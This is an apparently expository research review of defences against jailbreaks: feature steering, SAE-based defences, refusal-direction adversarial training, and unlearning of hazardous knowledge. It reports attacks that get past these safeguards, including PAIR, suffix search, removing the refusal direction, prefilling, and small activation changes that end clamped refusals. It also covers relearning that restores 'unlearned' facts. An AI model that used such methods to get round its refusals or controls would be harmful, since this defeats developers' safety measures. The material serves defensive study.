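The researchers split 808 harmful requests evenly between training and testing. They combined the training requests with five jailbreak templates to make 2,020 pairs. The tests used an adaptive attack and twelve fixed attacks, seven of which were absent from training. Six of those seven rewrite the request completely, so CC-Delta could not have learned from them, because it needs the request to appear word for word.

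They measured safety as 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers. They also measured general knowledge, fluency and instruction following, the last with requests that set explicit rules for the answer. The table below gives the best safety score each steering method reached without lowering any of these three measures by more than 10 points. The safety reminder is a short text added to the prompt.

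| Model | No defence | Safety reminder | Steering with full activations | CC-Delta | Instruction following, before and after CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 65.7 → 56.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 81.1 → 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 84.5 → 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 80.2 → 72.8 |

CC-Delta improved safety in every model, but at this limit it clearly outperformed steering with full activations only in Llama and Qwen. In Llama, the safety reminder worked better and had no measurable downside. CC-Delta lowered general knowledge scores by less than 3 points, much less than O'Brien and colleagues had found when clamping a single feature.

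Instruction following declined the most, roughly in proportion to the gain in safety. This may be because many jailbreaks are themselves instructions, such as to play a character or use a certain format. A vector that makes the model less responsive to those instructions may also make it less responsive to legitimate ones.

With no limit on the losses, CC-Delta reached safety scores of about 99 in all four models, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20 out of 100. Broken text counts as safe on the safety measure, so these scores are weak evidence of refusal.

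On attack types absent from training, CC-Delta had a better trade-off than steering with full activations in all four models. This is good evidence that the chosen features are not specific to the five training templates. On attack types included in training, steering with full activations was better in Gemma-2-9B.

The adaptive attack, PAIR, was much harder to stop. It uses another language model to revise a jailbreak up to twenty times in response to the target's answers. Without a defence, PAIR reduced safety to between 17 and 22. CC-Delta raised it only to between 25 and 36 under the 10-point limit on losses. With a 25-point limit, safety reached 63 to 68 in three models but only 34 in Gemma-2-9B.

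Under the 10-point limit, a commercial moderation filter that screened the prompts made every model safer than CC-Delta did. With the filter, safety was between 36 and 39 on the adaptive attack and between 79 and 84 on the others. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the filter, because the researchers assumed it had no effect on ordinary use and did not count harmless prompts it might have blocked. CC-Delta could reach higher safety than the filter, but only with larger losses elsewhere.

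### Sending activations through the autoencoder

The April 2026 study *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* by Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal tested a defence that doesn't target any features. The defence replaces the residual stream $h$ at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$ and leaves out the reconstruction error. The study tested it on six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

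The researchers used automated search to find attack suffixes, running it separately on each model with the SAE in place. With gradient-based search, the median success rate fell from 55 per cent without the SAE to 19 per cent with it. With gradient-free search, it fell from 19 to 10 per cent. An attacker who knows about the SAE can therefore still succeed, but less often within the same search budget.

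Part of a suffix's effect on the model may lie in the SAE's reconstruction error, which this defence discards. The SAE also made the search for a suffix harder. In Llama-3-8B, successive gradients pointed in more similar directions and the attack ended further from its target, as if the search had stalled.

Damage to the model could produce some of the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, Saiyed and colleagues tested suffixes developed on the unprotected model against SAEs of different sparsity. The suffixes succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time when the SAE used about 11 features per token and 21.2 per cent when it used about 310. An SAE with fewer active features usually reconstructs the model's activations less accurately, which could weaken both attacks and ordinary abilities. The researchers did not run a test of general ability that could separate the two explanations.

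The defence also made one model, Llama-3-8B, less safe on harmful requests with no suffix. The model gave harmful answers 26.1 per cent of the time with the SAE and 18.8 per cent without it. The SAE's reconstruction may have lost some of the information the model needed to refuse.

For 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, the result depended on how the answers were judged. Harmful answers fell on average from 23.2 to 16.0 per cent according to one classifier, and from 44.8 to 41.4 per cent, within the margin of error, according to another. A check for refusal phrases showed no meaningful change. The evidence for this defence is therefore much stronger for automatically generated suffixes than for jailbreaks in general.

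### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Run-time steering is meant to undo what a jailbreak does to the refusal features. A developer can instead train the model to refuse without relying on those features so heavily. This is a form of adversarial training, in which the model learns from examples that an attack has altered. Producing a new attack for every example takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for a substitute that takes less.

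Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, used removal of the refusal direction as the substitute. They had found that four kinds of jailbreak all moved activations roughly opposite to this direction. Their method, ReFAT, removes the direction from the activations on some of the harmful training prompts and trains the model to refuse anyway. It minimises

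$$-p\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{harmful}}\!\left[\log P(y\mid x,\,H-R)\right]-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{harmful}}\!\left[\log P(y\mid x,\,H)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{harmless}}\!\left[\log P(y\mid x,\,H)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the desired answer, which is a refusal for harmful prompts and a helpful reply for harmless ones. $H$ stands for the model's activations and $R$ for the refusal direction at each layer. The first term rewards refusing with the direction removed, and training removes it with probability $p$. The second rewards refusing with the direction intact, and the third helps preserve useful answers. The direction moves as the weights change, so ReFAT recalculates it every four training steps. After training, the model runs without intervention.

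ReFAT needs about 50 per cent more forward passes (runs of the model on an input) than ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier method that searches for adversarial prompts during training needs more than 2,500 times as many.

| Attack success, per cent | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction removed, original model | 53.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Refusal direction removed, ordinary refusal training | 50.8 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
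| Refusal direction removed, ReFAT | 10.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |
| PAIR, original model | 29.9 | 69.7 | 38.4 |
| PAIR, ordinary refusal training | 29.1 | 43.4 | 29.5 |
| PAIR, ReFAT | 11.5 | 21.8 | 8.8 |

The ordinary refusal training used the same data without removing the direction, so the comparison isolates the effect of removing it. ReFAT also improved resistance to PAIR, an attack that changes only the prompt, which suggests that the training did more than protect against one edit to the activations.

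The measured side effects were small. General knowledge scores changed by less than 1 point in all three models. In Mistral, the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 88.4 per cent, and ordinary refusal training caused the same fall.

Some automatically generated suffixes still worked on the trained Llama model, often by making it answer in another language or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal direction from more standard prompts and suggest using more varied ones.

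### Removing the direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a related method called DeepRefusal. It calculates one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens:

$$h'_{l,t}=h_{l,t}-Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h_{l,t})$$

The vector $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. $Q_l$ determines whether the method intervenes at layer $l$, and $M_{l,t}$ determines whether it intervenes at token $t$ in that layer. Each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At the researchers' preferred setting, $p=0.5$, the method removes the direction at about a quarter of layer-token pairs, so the model cannot rely on the direction surviving at any particular place.

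DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after it has begun to comply. Some training examples contain the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal. This prepares the model for prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of the answer and lets the model continue.

In Llama-3-8B, training cut the success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction from 92.5 to 0.2 per cent, and that of prefilling attacks from 86.8 to 0.4 per cent. The researchers recalculated the direction on the trained model, so an outdated direction does not explain the first drop. The success rate of an attack that hides requests in computer code also fell, from 87.1 to 0.2 per cent, although the training included no similar attack.

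The other models remained partly vulnerable after training. Removing the direction from Llama-2-7B still worked on 36.9 per cent of requests, down from 90.4 per cent before training. The code attack on Mistral-7B worked on 73.5 per cent, down from 86.5 per cent. These results are a reason to test each model separately instead of assuming that the training transfers.

Protection depended sharply on how often the training removed the direction. The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B, with over-refusal measured on harmless requests.

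| Value of $p$ | Success of removing the direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came between 0.3 and 0.5, while over-refusal kept rising above 0.5. The success rate at 0.5 is 3.3 per cent here but 0.2 per cent in the paper's main results, and Xie and colleagues do not explain the difference.

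General knowledge in Llama-3-8B barely changed, and arithmetic accuracy fell from 75.4 to 72.4 per cent. Conversation quality, graded by another model, fell more noticeably, from 6.89 to 5.94. Ordinary refusal training also lowered it, to 6.27, so much of the loss comes from fine-tuning on this data.

Xie and colleagues also tried recalculating the direction during training, as ReFAT does. Attacking the resulting model by removing the direction succeeded on 75.8 per cent of requests, much worse than Yu and colleagues reported for the same family of model. Xie and colleagues found that the recalculated directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. But prefilling attacks also succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time against this variant, compared with 3.0 per cent against a model trained with harmful openings and no removal. Something else may therefore have gone wrong in the run,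 so this result is weak evidence against ReFAT.

### Steering compared with training

A developer can easily adjust a steering vector, raising its strength for a high-risk service, lowering it for a programming tool, or applying it only when a gate detects a suspicious prompt. Training sets one balance between safety and usefulness, and changing it requires training the model again. But training can teach the model to treat harmful and harmless prompts differently, while an ungated steering vector applies the same change to both.

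Training seems to be more specific than steering in the published results, since ReFAT and DeepRefusal hardly changed general knowledge scores. However, the steering and training studies used different attacks and judges, so the results do not settle the question. Even without a defence, PAIR succeeded on 30 per cent of requests to Llama-3-8B in the ReFAT study, while answers from Llama-3.1-8B averaged 83 out of 100 for harmfulness in the CC-Delta study. The models and measures also differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

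The CC-Delta study compares its method directly with latent adversarial training, which adds the most damaging changes it can find to the activations and trains the model to behave safely despite them. In Qwen2.5-7B, latent adversarial training scored 79.5 for safety and 76.5 for instruction following. CC-Delta scored lower on both under the 10-point limit, with 70.4 and 72.8. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model scored 99.8 for safety, but its fluency fell to 31.6 and its instruction following to 17.4. Latent adversarial training used more data than CC-Delta, and its results varied far more between models.

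Robustness depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker who can reach it only through the developer's service cannot turn off a steering vector, but can search for prompts that succeed despite it. Anyone who can download the model can leave the vector out. ReFAT and DeepRefusal build the protection into the weights, so removing the usual refusal direction works less well. A model may still have other refusal directions that an attacker could remove, and further training could weaken its refusals again. Xie and colleagues excluded fine-tuning attacks from their study.

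*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) proposes a defence that a developer can apply to the weights of a finished model. It aims to corrupt an attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. It then removes a separate over-refusal direction from the weights so that the model answers harmless requests again.

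## Whether holding features fixed blocks the behaviour

Clamping a refusal feature to a high value makes a model refuse more often, so the feature influences refusal, but the model might still be able to answer a harmful request while the clamp is on. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. A set of features is a *causal handle* on a behaviour if changing the features changes the behaviour. It is a *complete bottleneck* if every internal route to the behaviour passes through it, so that holding the features fixed blocks the behaviour.

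Changing a set of features can change a behaviour even when the behaviour also depends on other parts of the activation. Suppose an activation is $h=(2,\,1,\,0.5)$ and the SAE reconstructs only the first two entries, leaving the third as reconstruction error. The behaviour appears when $h_1+2h_3$ exceeds 2.

| Step | Activation | Score | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (2, 1, 0.5) | 3 | Present |
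| Set the first entry to zero | (0, 1, 0.5) | 1 | Absent |
| Then raise the third entry by 0.6 | (0, 1, 1.1) | 2.2 | Present |

The first feature is a causal handle, because setting it to zero stops the behaviour, but it is not a complete bottleneck, because the behaviour returns while the feature is still at zero. An auditor who watched only the SAE's features would see the same values, 0 and 1, before and after the last step. Backup features can also keep a set of features from being a complete bottleneck, but in this example the behaviour can return without another feature switching on.

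With the first entry at zero, the behaviour requires the third entry to be above 1. If some prompt can raise it that far, the clamp will fail in ordinary use. Otherwise, the clamp will hold against anyone who only types text, even though the feature is not a complete bottleneck.

### A stress test with the clamp switched on

Cui and colleagues clamped features to suppress a behaviour, then tested whether a small change to the residual stream could bring it back while the clamp stayed on. They restricted the change so that it would keep those features close to their clamped values. They counted only cases in which the model showed the behaviour without the clamp and lost it with the clamp, since in other cases there was nothing to restore.

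| Test | Behaviour the clamp suppressed | Cases restored |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Choosing the right answer to a biology question | 90 of 91 |
| Grammar | Naming the right one of two people in a sentence | 37 of 37 |
| Refusal | Answering a harmful request | 23 of 24 |
| Refusal, second set of prompts | Answering a harmful request | 43 of 43 |

The refusal tests used Gemma-2B. The clamp raised refusal features, as in the defence that O'Brien and colleagues had tried, so the behaviour it suppressed was answering. A case counted as restored when the model no longer refused.

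The restriction matters because an unrestricted change could undo the clamp. In the knowledge test, unrestricted changes restored all 91 answers but moved the clamped features substantially. Restricted changes restored 90 with no measured movement in those features. In another test, a probe had to recognise categories such as a person's profession after the researchers ablated the relevant features. Restricted changes restored 74.9 per cent of the lost detections, compared with 81.9 per cent for unrestricted changes.

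The clamp held less firmly in the first refusal test. On average, the clamped features moved by about 13 per cent of their combined size, nearly all of it downwards, towards weaker refusal. But replaying only these changes did not end any refusals, so they cannot explain the result by themselves.

The changes were fairly small. On the second set of harmful prompts, they averaged about 5 per cent of the size of the activations they altered. The researchers also varied the permitted size of the changes on six of the knowledge cases. The smallest changes restored none of the answers, somewhat larger ones restored four, and even larger ones restored all six.

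### How much a restored answer shows

The refusal samples are small. With 23 successes out of 24, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 80 to 99 per cent. The clamped model refused 203 of 520 harmful requests, but for 179 of those, the model had already refused or opened its answer with a safety warning without the clamp. The test therefore covers only the remaining 24 requests, on which this particular clamp made a difference.

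Ending a refusal is also easier than restoring the original answer. Only 15 of the 24 recovered answers resembled what the model had written without the clamp, and only 12 met a stricter standard. In the second set of 43, 19 resembled the original answer and 14 met the stricter standard. An automatic check of how the first 24 answers opened classed 19 as likely answers, 4 as partial refusals and 1 as a refusal or broken text. People had not yet checked the answers, so 23 of 24 is a count of refusals that ended, and the number of useful harmful answers may be much lower.

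The 91 cases in the knowledge test may cover only a few distinct questions. Each question had four options, and the researchers tried all 24 orderings of them. Each case is one ordering, so the 91 cases could come from as few as four questions.

The knowledge test also has a deeper problem, because Cui and colleagues knew the right answers and looked for changes that would produce them. A change found this way might revive knowledge that the clamp had suppressed, or it might just push the model towards a particular option. They do not report a control that looks for equally small changes that make the model choose a given wrong answer. If those worked as often, the result would show that internal changes can easily control the model's choice, but it would be little evidence of retained knowledge.

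Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Hidden, Not Deleted* why recovery needs a control of this kind. They built small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and rebuild them, then trained the networks to stop reporting one feature, B. They tried two ways of restoring the output for B in 100 networks. Resetting the output's bias, a single number, raised the average AUROC for detecting B from 0.505, close to chance, to 0.815. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed score also produced a large output, but the AUROC fell to 0.159 because the output was usually larger when B was absent. Someone who tested only inputs containing B could have mistaken this for a recovery.

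This objection is weaker for refusal. The model had answered the same requests without the clamp, so it could produce some answer. The experiment only had to test whether the clamp made the model refuse, and on nearly all of these requests it did not.

### The reconstruction error as a route

To find out which part of each change ended the refusal, Cui and colleagues split it, written $\delta$ below, into a change in the SAE's reconstruction and a change in the reconstruction error:

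$$\delta=\Delta\hat h+\Delta e$$

They further split $\Delta\hat h$ into the part from the clamped features and the part from all the others, then added one part at a time to the activations with the clamp still on.

| Part of the change replayed | Refusals ended, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Whole change | 23 |
| Change in the reconstruction error | 23 |
| Change in the unclamped features | 2 |
| Change in the clamped features | 0 |

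The reconstruction error was therefore enough to restore nearly all the non-refusals. The answers restored this way resembled the originals in 14 cases, compared with 15 for the whole change. When the researchers left out the unclamped features that had changed most, the rest of the change still ended 21 refusals, so it is unlikely that a few backup features in the dictionary replaced the clamped ones.

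This result means that an auditor could check every feature in the dictionary, find the refusal features near their clamped values, and still miss the change that made the model answer.

This result is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the reconstruction error to decide whether to answer. The restriction discouraged changes to the clamped features from the start, so their score of zero is unsurprising. The other features may have scored low because an SAE sets weak readings to zero. Suppose a feature becomes active only when its reading exceeds 1, and a change raises that reading from 0 to 0.6. The feature stays at zero and the reconstruction stays the same, so the whole change counts as reconstruction error even though it points along a feature in the dictionary. A later layer could still respond to it. Researchers could measure how much this matters by splitting random changes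 of the same size between features and reconstruction error in the same way.

Other evidence suggests that the error is more than noise. Shi and colleagues review a study of Gemma 2 models in which a linear formula predicted part of the error from the activation. Averaged across the entries of the error, it explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70 to 95 per cent of its variance explained. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, which would happen if some kinds of content were hard to express as a sum of a few features.

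The error can also carry influence in unaltered runs. Shi and colleagues discuss an 18-layer model in which researchers traced paths from the prompt to the output through a dictionary of 10 million features, and 39 per cent of the influence passed through error terms. Unlike an ordinary SAE, that dictionary spanned several layers, so the figure does not apply directly to SAEs. The closest example for refusal is the disguised question about detecting bombs, where Chen and Lindsey traced Claude's refusal mostly to error nodes without adding anything to the activations.

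How much of refusal ends up in an SAE's error may depend on the text the SAE was trained on. In the small Qwen model studied in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, it took more than 32 features from an SAE trained on web text to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from an SAE trained on chats. This is probably because harmful instructions are rare on the web, so an SAE with a limited number of features gains little by devoting one to them. Clamping features from the web-trained SAE could therefore miss much of what a chat-trained SAE would have captured.

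### Routes that the model may not normally use

A change that restores a behaviour might work through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that an internal edit can have the expected effect by activating a "dormant parallel pathway". Activity in this pathway can affect the output, but it does not vary across the inputs under study.

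*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives an example in which each activation is a pair of numbers. Suppose the activations for two prompts differ by $(1,0)$, and the output depends only on the second number. Copying the whole activation from one prompt to the other leaves the output unchanged. Copying only the part of the difference along the diagonal changes the activation by $(0.5,\,0.5)$, so the output rises by 0.5. The partial edit has an effect that copying the whole activation doesn't, because it changes the second number, which is the same for both prompts.

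This can happen in trained models when researchers select an edit for its effect. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to change the model's verdict on film reviews. Copying activations along that direction just before the output moved the verdict about three times as far as replacing the whole review did. Across their 14 models, most of the excess at that point in the network disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input rather than to produce a larger one. Their experiments used base models and copied activations between prompts, so they don't show how large the effects would be for clamps on refusal features. But Cui and colleagues also selected changes for their effect, and some of those changes could have used dormant routes.

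*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, where they can activate hidden pathways. This applies to both the clamp and the change that defeats it. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that language models can be very sensitive to internal changes. We would therefore expect the behaviour to return in some cases even with a fairly good clamp.

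How strongly the experiment counts against completeness therefore depends on the definition. Cui and colleagues require that no small change of the permitted kind can restore the behaviour, and their clamps fail that test. If completeness covers only the routes that the model uses on real prompts, the experiment gives reason to doubt that the clamped features are complete but does not rule it out. They might include every route in normal use and still leave an unused one available.

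Tanyel and Ayvaz call a site a complete cut if the output depends on the input only through the activations there. The structure of an ordinary transformer makes the residual stream at one layer, taken over all tokens, a complete cut. The SAE features at that layer are not a complete cut, because the reconstruction error also carries information to later layers. Holding the whole stream fixed would block every route from the prompt to the output, but the model would then give the same output for every prompt.

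### What typed text can reach

The stress test altered activations directly, which a user typing text cannot do. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. A model accepts a finite number of prompts up to a given length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. The proof covers random vectors and the usual average difference between two sets of prompts. Even if someone chose a vector to match another prompt's activation exactly at one token, the match would almost surely fail at the next. The researchers also searched for matching prompts in three open models and found none.

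The theorem rules out a prompt that exactly reproduces the altered activation, but restoring a behaviour does not require an exact match. In the three-number example, the change raised the third entry to 1.1, but any value above 1 would have worked, so a prompt that produced 1.04 would defeat the clamp. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come. The theorem also concerns a single vector added at every token, whereas Cui and colleagues used a different change for each prompt.

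Multi-turn jailbreaks got past the clamp of O'Brien and colleagues, so typed text can defeat some clamps. Nobody has compared such jailbreaks with the internal changes on the same clamp, so the jailbreaks may have worked differently. Researchers could test this by collecting prompts that get past a clamp and checking whether they shift the reconstruction error in the same direction as the internal changes.

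Models can also recover from steering without outside intervention. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions while steering them towards an unrelated topic. When they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions during a question about probability, it began by describing people standing and sitting, then said it had made a mistake and returned to probability. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of trials, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

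Telling the largest model to stop and get back on track when it noticed a digression raised its rate to 14.8 per cent. Ordinary text can therefore help a model resist steering that remains active. But the steering in this study was off-topic and only moderately strong, and it added a vector without holding any feature at a fixed value. Much of the initial correction also seems to come from the model reading its own off-topic text. In a control, an unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself more often than the steered one. The study shows that recovery can happen without a search for internal changes, but it does not estimate how often a clamped model would stop refusing.

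### Clamping more features, and other remedies

If a clamp is incomplete, an obvious response is to add more features to it. Cui and colleagues tried sets of 5 to 61 refusal features at one layer and selected the test cases again for each set.

| Features clamped | Cases in which the clamp suppressed an answer | Non-refusal restored | Resembled the original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 16 | 15 (88%) |
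| 10 | 36 | 36 | 27 (75%) |
| 20 | 45 | 42 | 31 (69%) |
| 30 | 59 | 58 | 28 (47%) |
| 61 | 64 | 64 | 8 (13%) |

Clamping more features suppressed more answers, but small changes still ended at least 93 per cent of the refusals at every clamp size. The restored text resembled the original less as the clamp grew, which Cui and colleagues attribute to damage from the clamp rather than better protection. From 30 features upwards, they used a looser standard that also counted broken openings as suppressed answers, so the lower rows partly measure how often the clamp disrupted the model's writing. The clamped features also drifted further here than in the first refusal test, by between 24 and 48 per cent, so these recoveries are weaker evidence that the clamp had stayed in place.

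The sweep did not measure performance on harmless requests. O'Brien and colleagues had found that clamping even one feature strongly enough could ruin a model's arithmetic, so a clamp on 61 features would probably be unusable in a chat service. Adding features from the same dictionary also leaves the reconstruction error free to vary. A larger dictionary would not necessarily solve this. Shi and colleagues report one set of measurements on Gemma 2 9B in which the unexplained share of the variance fell as dictionaries grew, but the fitted curve levelled off at about 19 per cent. That figure is an extrapolation beyond the dictionary sizes anyone tested.

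Cui and colleagues propose three other remedies, none of which they tested. A developer could monitor the reconstruction error as well as the features. This would at least cover the route responsible for most of the recovery, but harmless prompts also produce reconstruction errors, and a monitor would have to distinguish these from the errors behind the recovery. Deleting the error is blunter, and had mixed results in the defence that Saiyed and colleagues studied.

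The second proposal is to constrain several layers, or the whole course of an answer, instead of a few features at fixed points. A change missed at one layer might then be caught at another. However, the first refusal test already used features from several layers, and 23 of its 24 refusals still ended. Extending the clamp is therefore unlikely to be enough if the error at each layer can still change.

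The third is to train the intervention against attempts at recovery. The closest existing method is latent adversarial training, whose side effects differed sharply between models in the comparison with CC-Delta. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that perturbing the activations during training can expose failures without anyone finding a prompt that triggers them.

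The toy networks of Samanta and colleagues suggest that training might achieve more than a clamp because it can change the network's internal representation. Resetting the bias restored detection of B when training had left that representation fixed. But when training could change it at full speed, the signal for B shrank to about a hundredth of its original size and resetting the bias no longer helped (AUROC 0.501). More flexible predictors could still detect traces of B in the network's internal state.

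## Whether hazardous knowledge is removed or hidden

A model may refuse to explain how to make a weapon even though its weights contain the knowledge. Another model may lack the knowledge, so that no rewording of the request and no change to its activations could produce the explanation. The two models can look the same on an ordinary test. The difference matters most once people can download a model, because they can then disable its refusals and extract knowledge that is still in the weights.

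A model can score no better than chance on a test and still contain the knowledge being tested. When Goel and colleagues added a statement of harmful intent to each question, Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell to about chance, although the model still represented the right answer internally.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, divides unlearning methods into two families. Inference-time methods change the prompt, the activations or the output while the model runs, and weight-based methods train the model further. Clamping a feature is an inference-time method, so anyone who runs the model without the clamp is running the original model. Cui and colleagues recovered suppressed biology answers even with a clamp on.

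### Unlearning with SAE features

In 2024, researchers tested whether SAE features could be used to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small chat models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B. They used part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of 3,668 four-option questions, 1,273 of them on biology, that serves as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) selected features related to biology and clamped each one to a negative value whenever it became active. If a feature's activation is 3 and the clamp value is $-20$, clamping moves the residual stream 23 units against the feature's direction, while ablation moves it 3.

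Clamping single features to negative values made the models fail some of the biology questions with little effect on other subjects. Ablating the features did not work. This suggests that the models could answer without what these features contributed, and that the negative clamp worked by disrupting later layers rather than by removing a fact they needed. Clamping several features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a weight-based method. RMU trains a model so that hazardous text disturbs its activations while harmless text leaves them mostly unchanged.

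*Don't Forget It!* proposes a conditional form of clamping that preserved more harmless knowledge than either the original clamp or RMU. Conditional clamping still does not change the model's weights. Researchers have since fine-tuned models to suppress selected SAE features without clamping, so that the suppression remains when someone downloads the weights.

### Why changed weights can still hold a fact

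Unlearning methods usually train a model until it stops giving certain answers. Suppose a network stores each fact $i$ as a number $k_i$ and multiplies all of them by one shared weight $g$ before the output:

$$\text{output for fact } i = g\,k_i$$

Training can suppress every fact by lowering a single weight, $g$, to zero. The stored values stay in place, so anyone who raises $g$ again recovers all the facts.

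Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a much stricter standard for removal. They consider questions whose answers nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been the other one, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Writing $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after the original training and $U$ for the unlearning method, they require

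$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A choice between two equally likely answers carries one bit. If an attacker can use the weights to pick the right answer 90 per cent of the time, this proves that the weights still reveal at least 0.53 bits about it. A failed attack sets no upper limit on the remaining information, because a better attack might succeed. It only makes it more likely that the information is gone.

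### Relearning some facts to see whether others return

Deeb and Roger turned the definition into a test. They took facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of different events, and divided them into five parts. After applying unlearning to all five, they fine-tuned the model on four and measured its accuracy on the fifth. Correct answers on the fifth part could hardly come from the retraining, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

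In the shared-weight example, relearning one fact raises $g$, and the other facts return without being retaught. But the test cannot detect every kind of hiding.

| What unlearning did | Fact 2 after relearning fact 1 | Is fact 2 still in the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Set one shared weight to zero | Returns | Yes |
| Set a separate weight for each fact to zero | Stays missing | Yes |
| Erased each stored value | Stays missing | No |

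The researchers mainly used Llama-3-8B and three unlearning methods. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, makes the unwanted text less likely while training the model to keep the rest. The third trains the model on wrong answers. They counted only versions that lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep, and summarised the results as

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

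For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. A model that scored 66 per cent where the original scored 75, for example, would have a recovery rate of 88 per cent. Guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, a recovery rate of 33 per cent in this example. The observed rates are far above that, so most of the information had survived.

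Retraining brought back much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten, even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept dropped to 25 per cent. The need to preserve other knowledge therefore does not explain the result.

The result was different for facts the researchers had added themselves by fine-tuning the model on the birth years of people with random names. After unlearning, gradient difference and training on wrong answers had recovery rates below 35 per cent, while RMU's was still high. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2 per cent accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100 per cent, the two lower recovery rates are near what a model that never learned the facts would produce, so these two methods may have nearly removed them.

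Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, although they tried only one dataset of invented facts taught through fine-tuning. Unlearning methods may therefore seem more thorough in tests on invented facts than they would be on knowledge from pretraining.

They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent. They warn that the test might miss facts that are each hidden in a separate part of the model, as in the second row of the table.

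### Cybersecurity knowledge in 23 unlearned models

In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (23 November 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked inside public models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP to find out how the unlearning worked. They found that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

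A press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. The benchmark usually asks the model for the letter of an option, and some models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. By that measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

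This is strong evidence that the letter scores overstated the forgetting. It is weaker evidence of how much knowledge remained, because the wording of a right answer can make it more plausible even to a model that was not trained on the subject. Running the same comparison on a model trained without the cybersecurity texts would separate the effect of wording from that of remaining knowledge. The other nine models have not been shown to lack the knowledge either, since it might be hidden more thoroughly in them.

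According to 新智元, knowledge stayed hidden in the models in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity triggers a disruption in the model's internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that training has tied to particular inputs. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. RMU would fit too, since it is designed to disturb activations on hazardous text.

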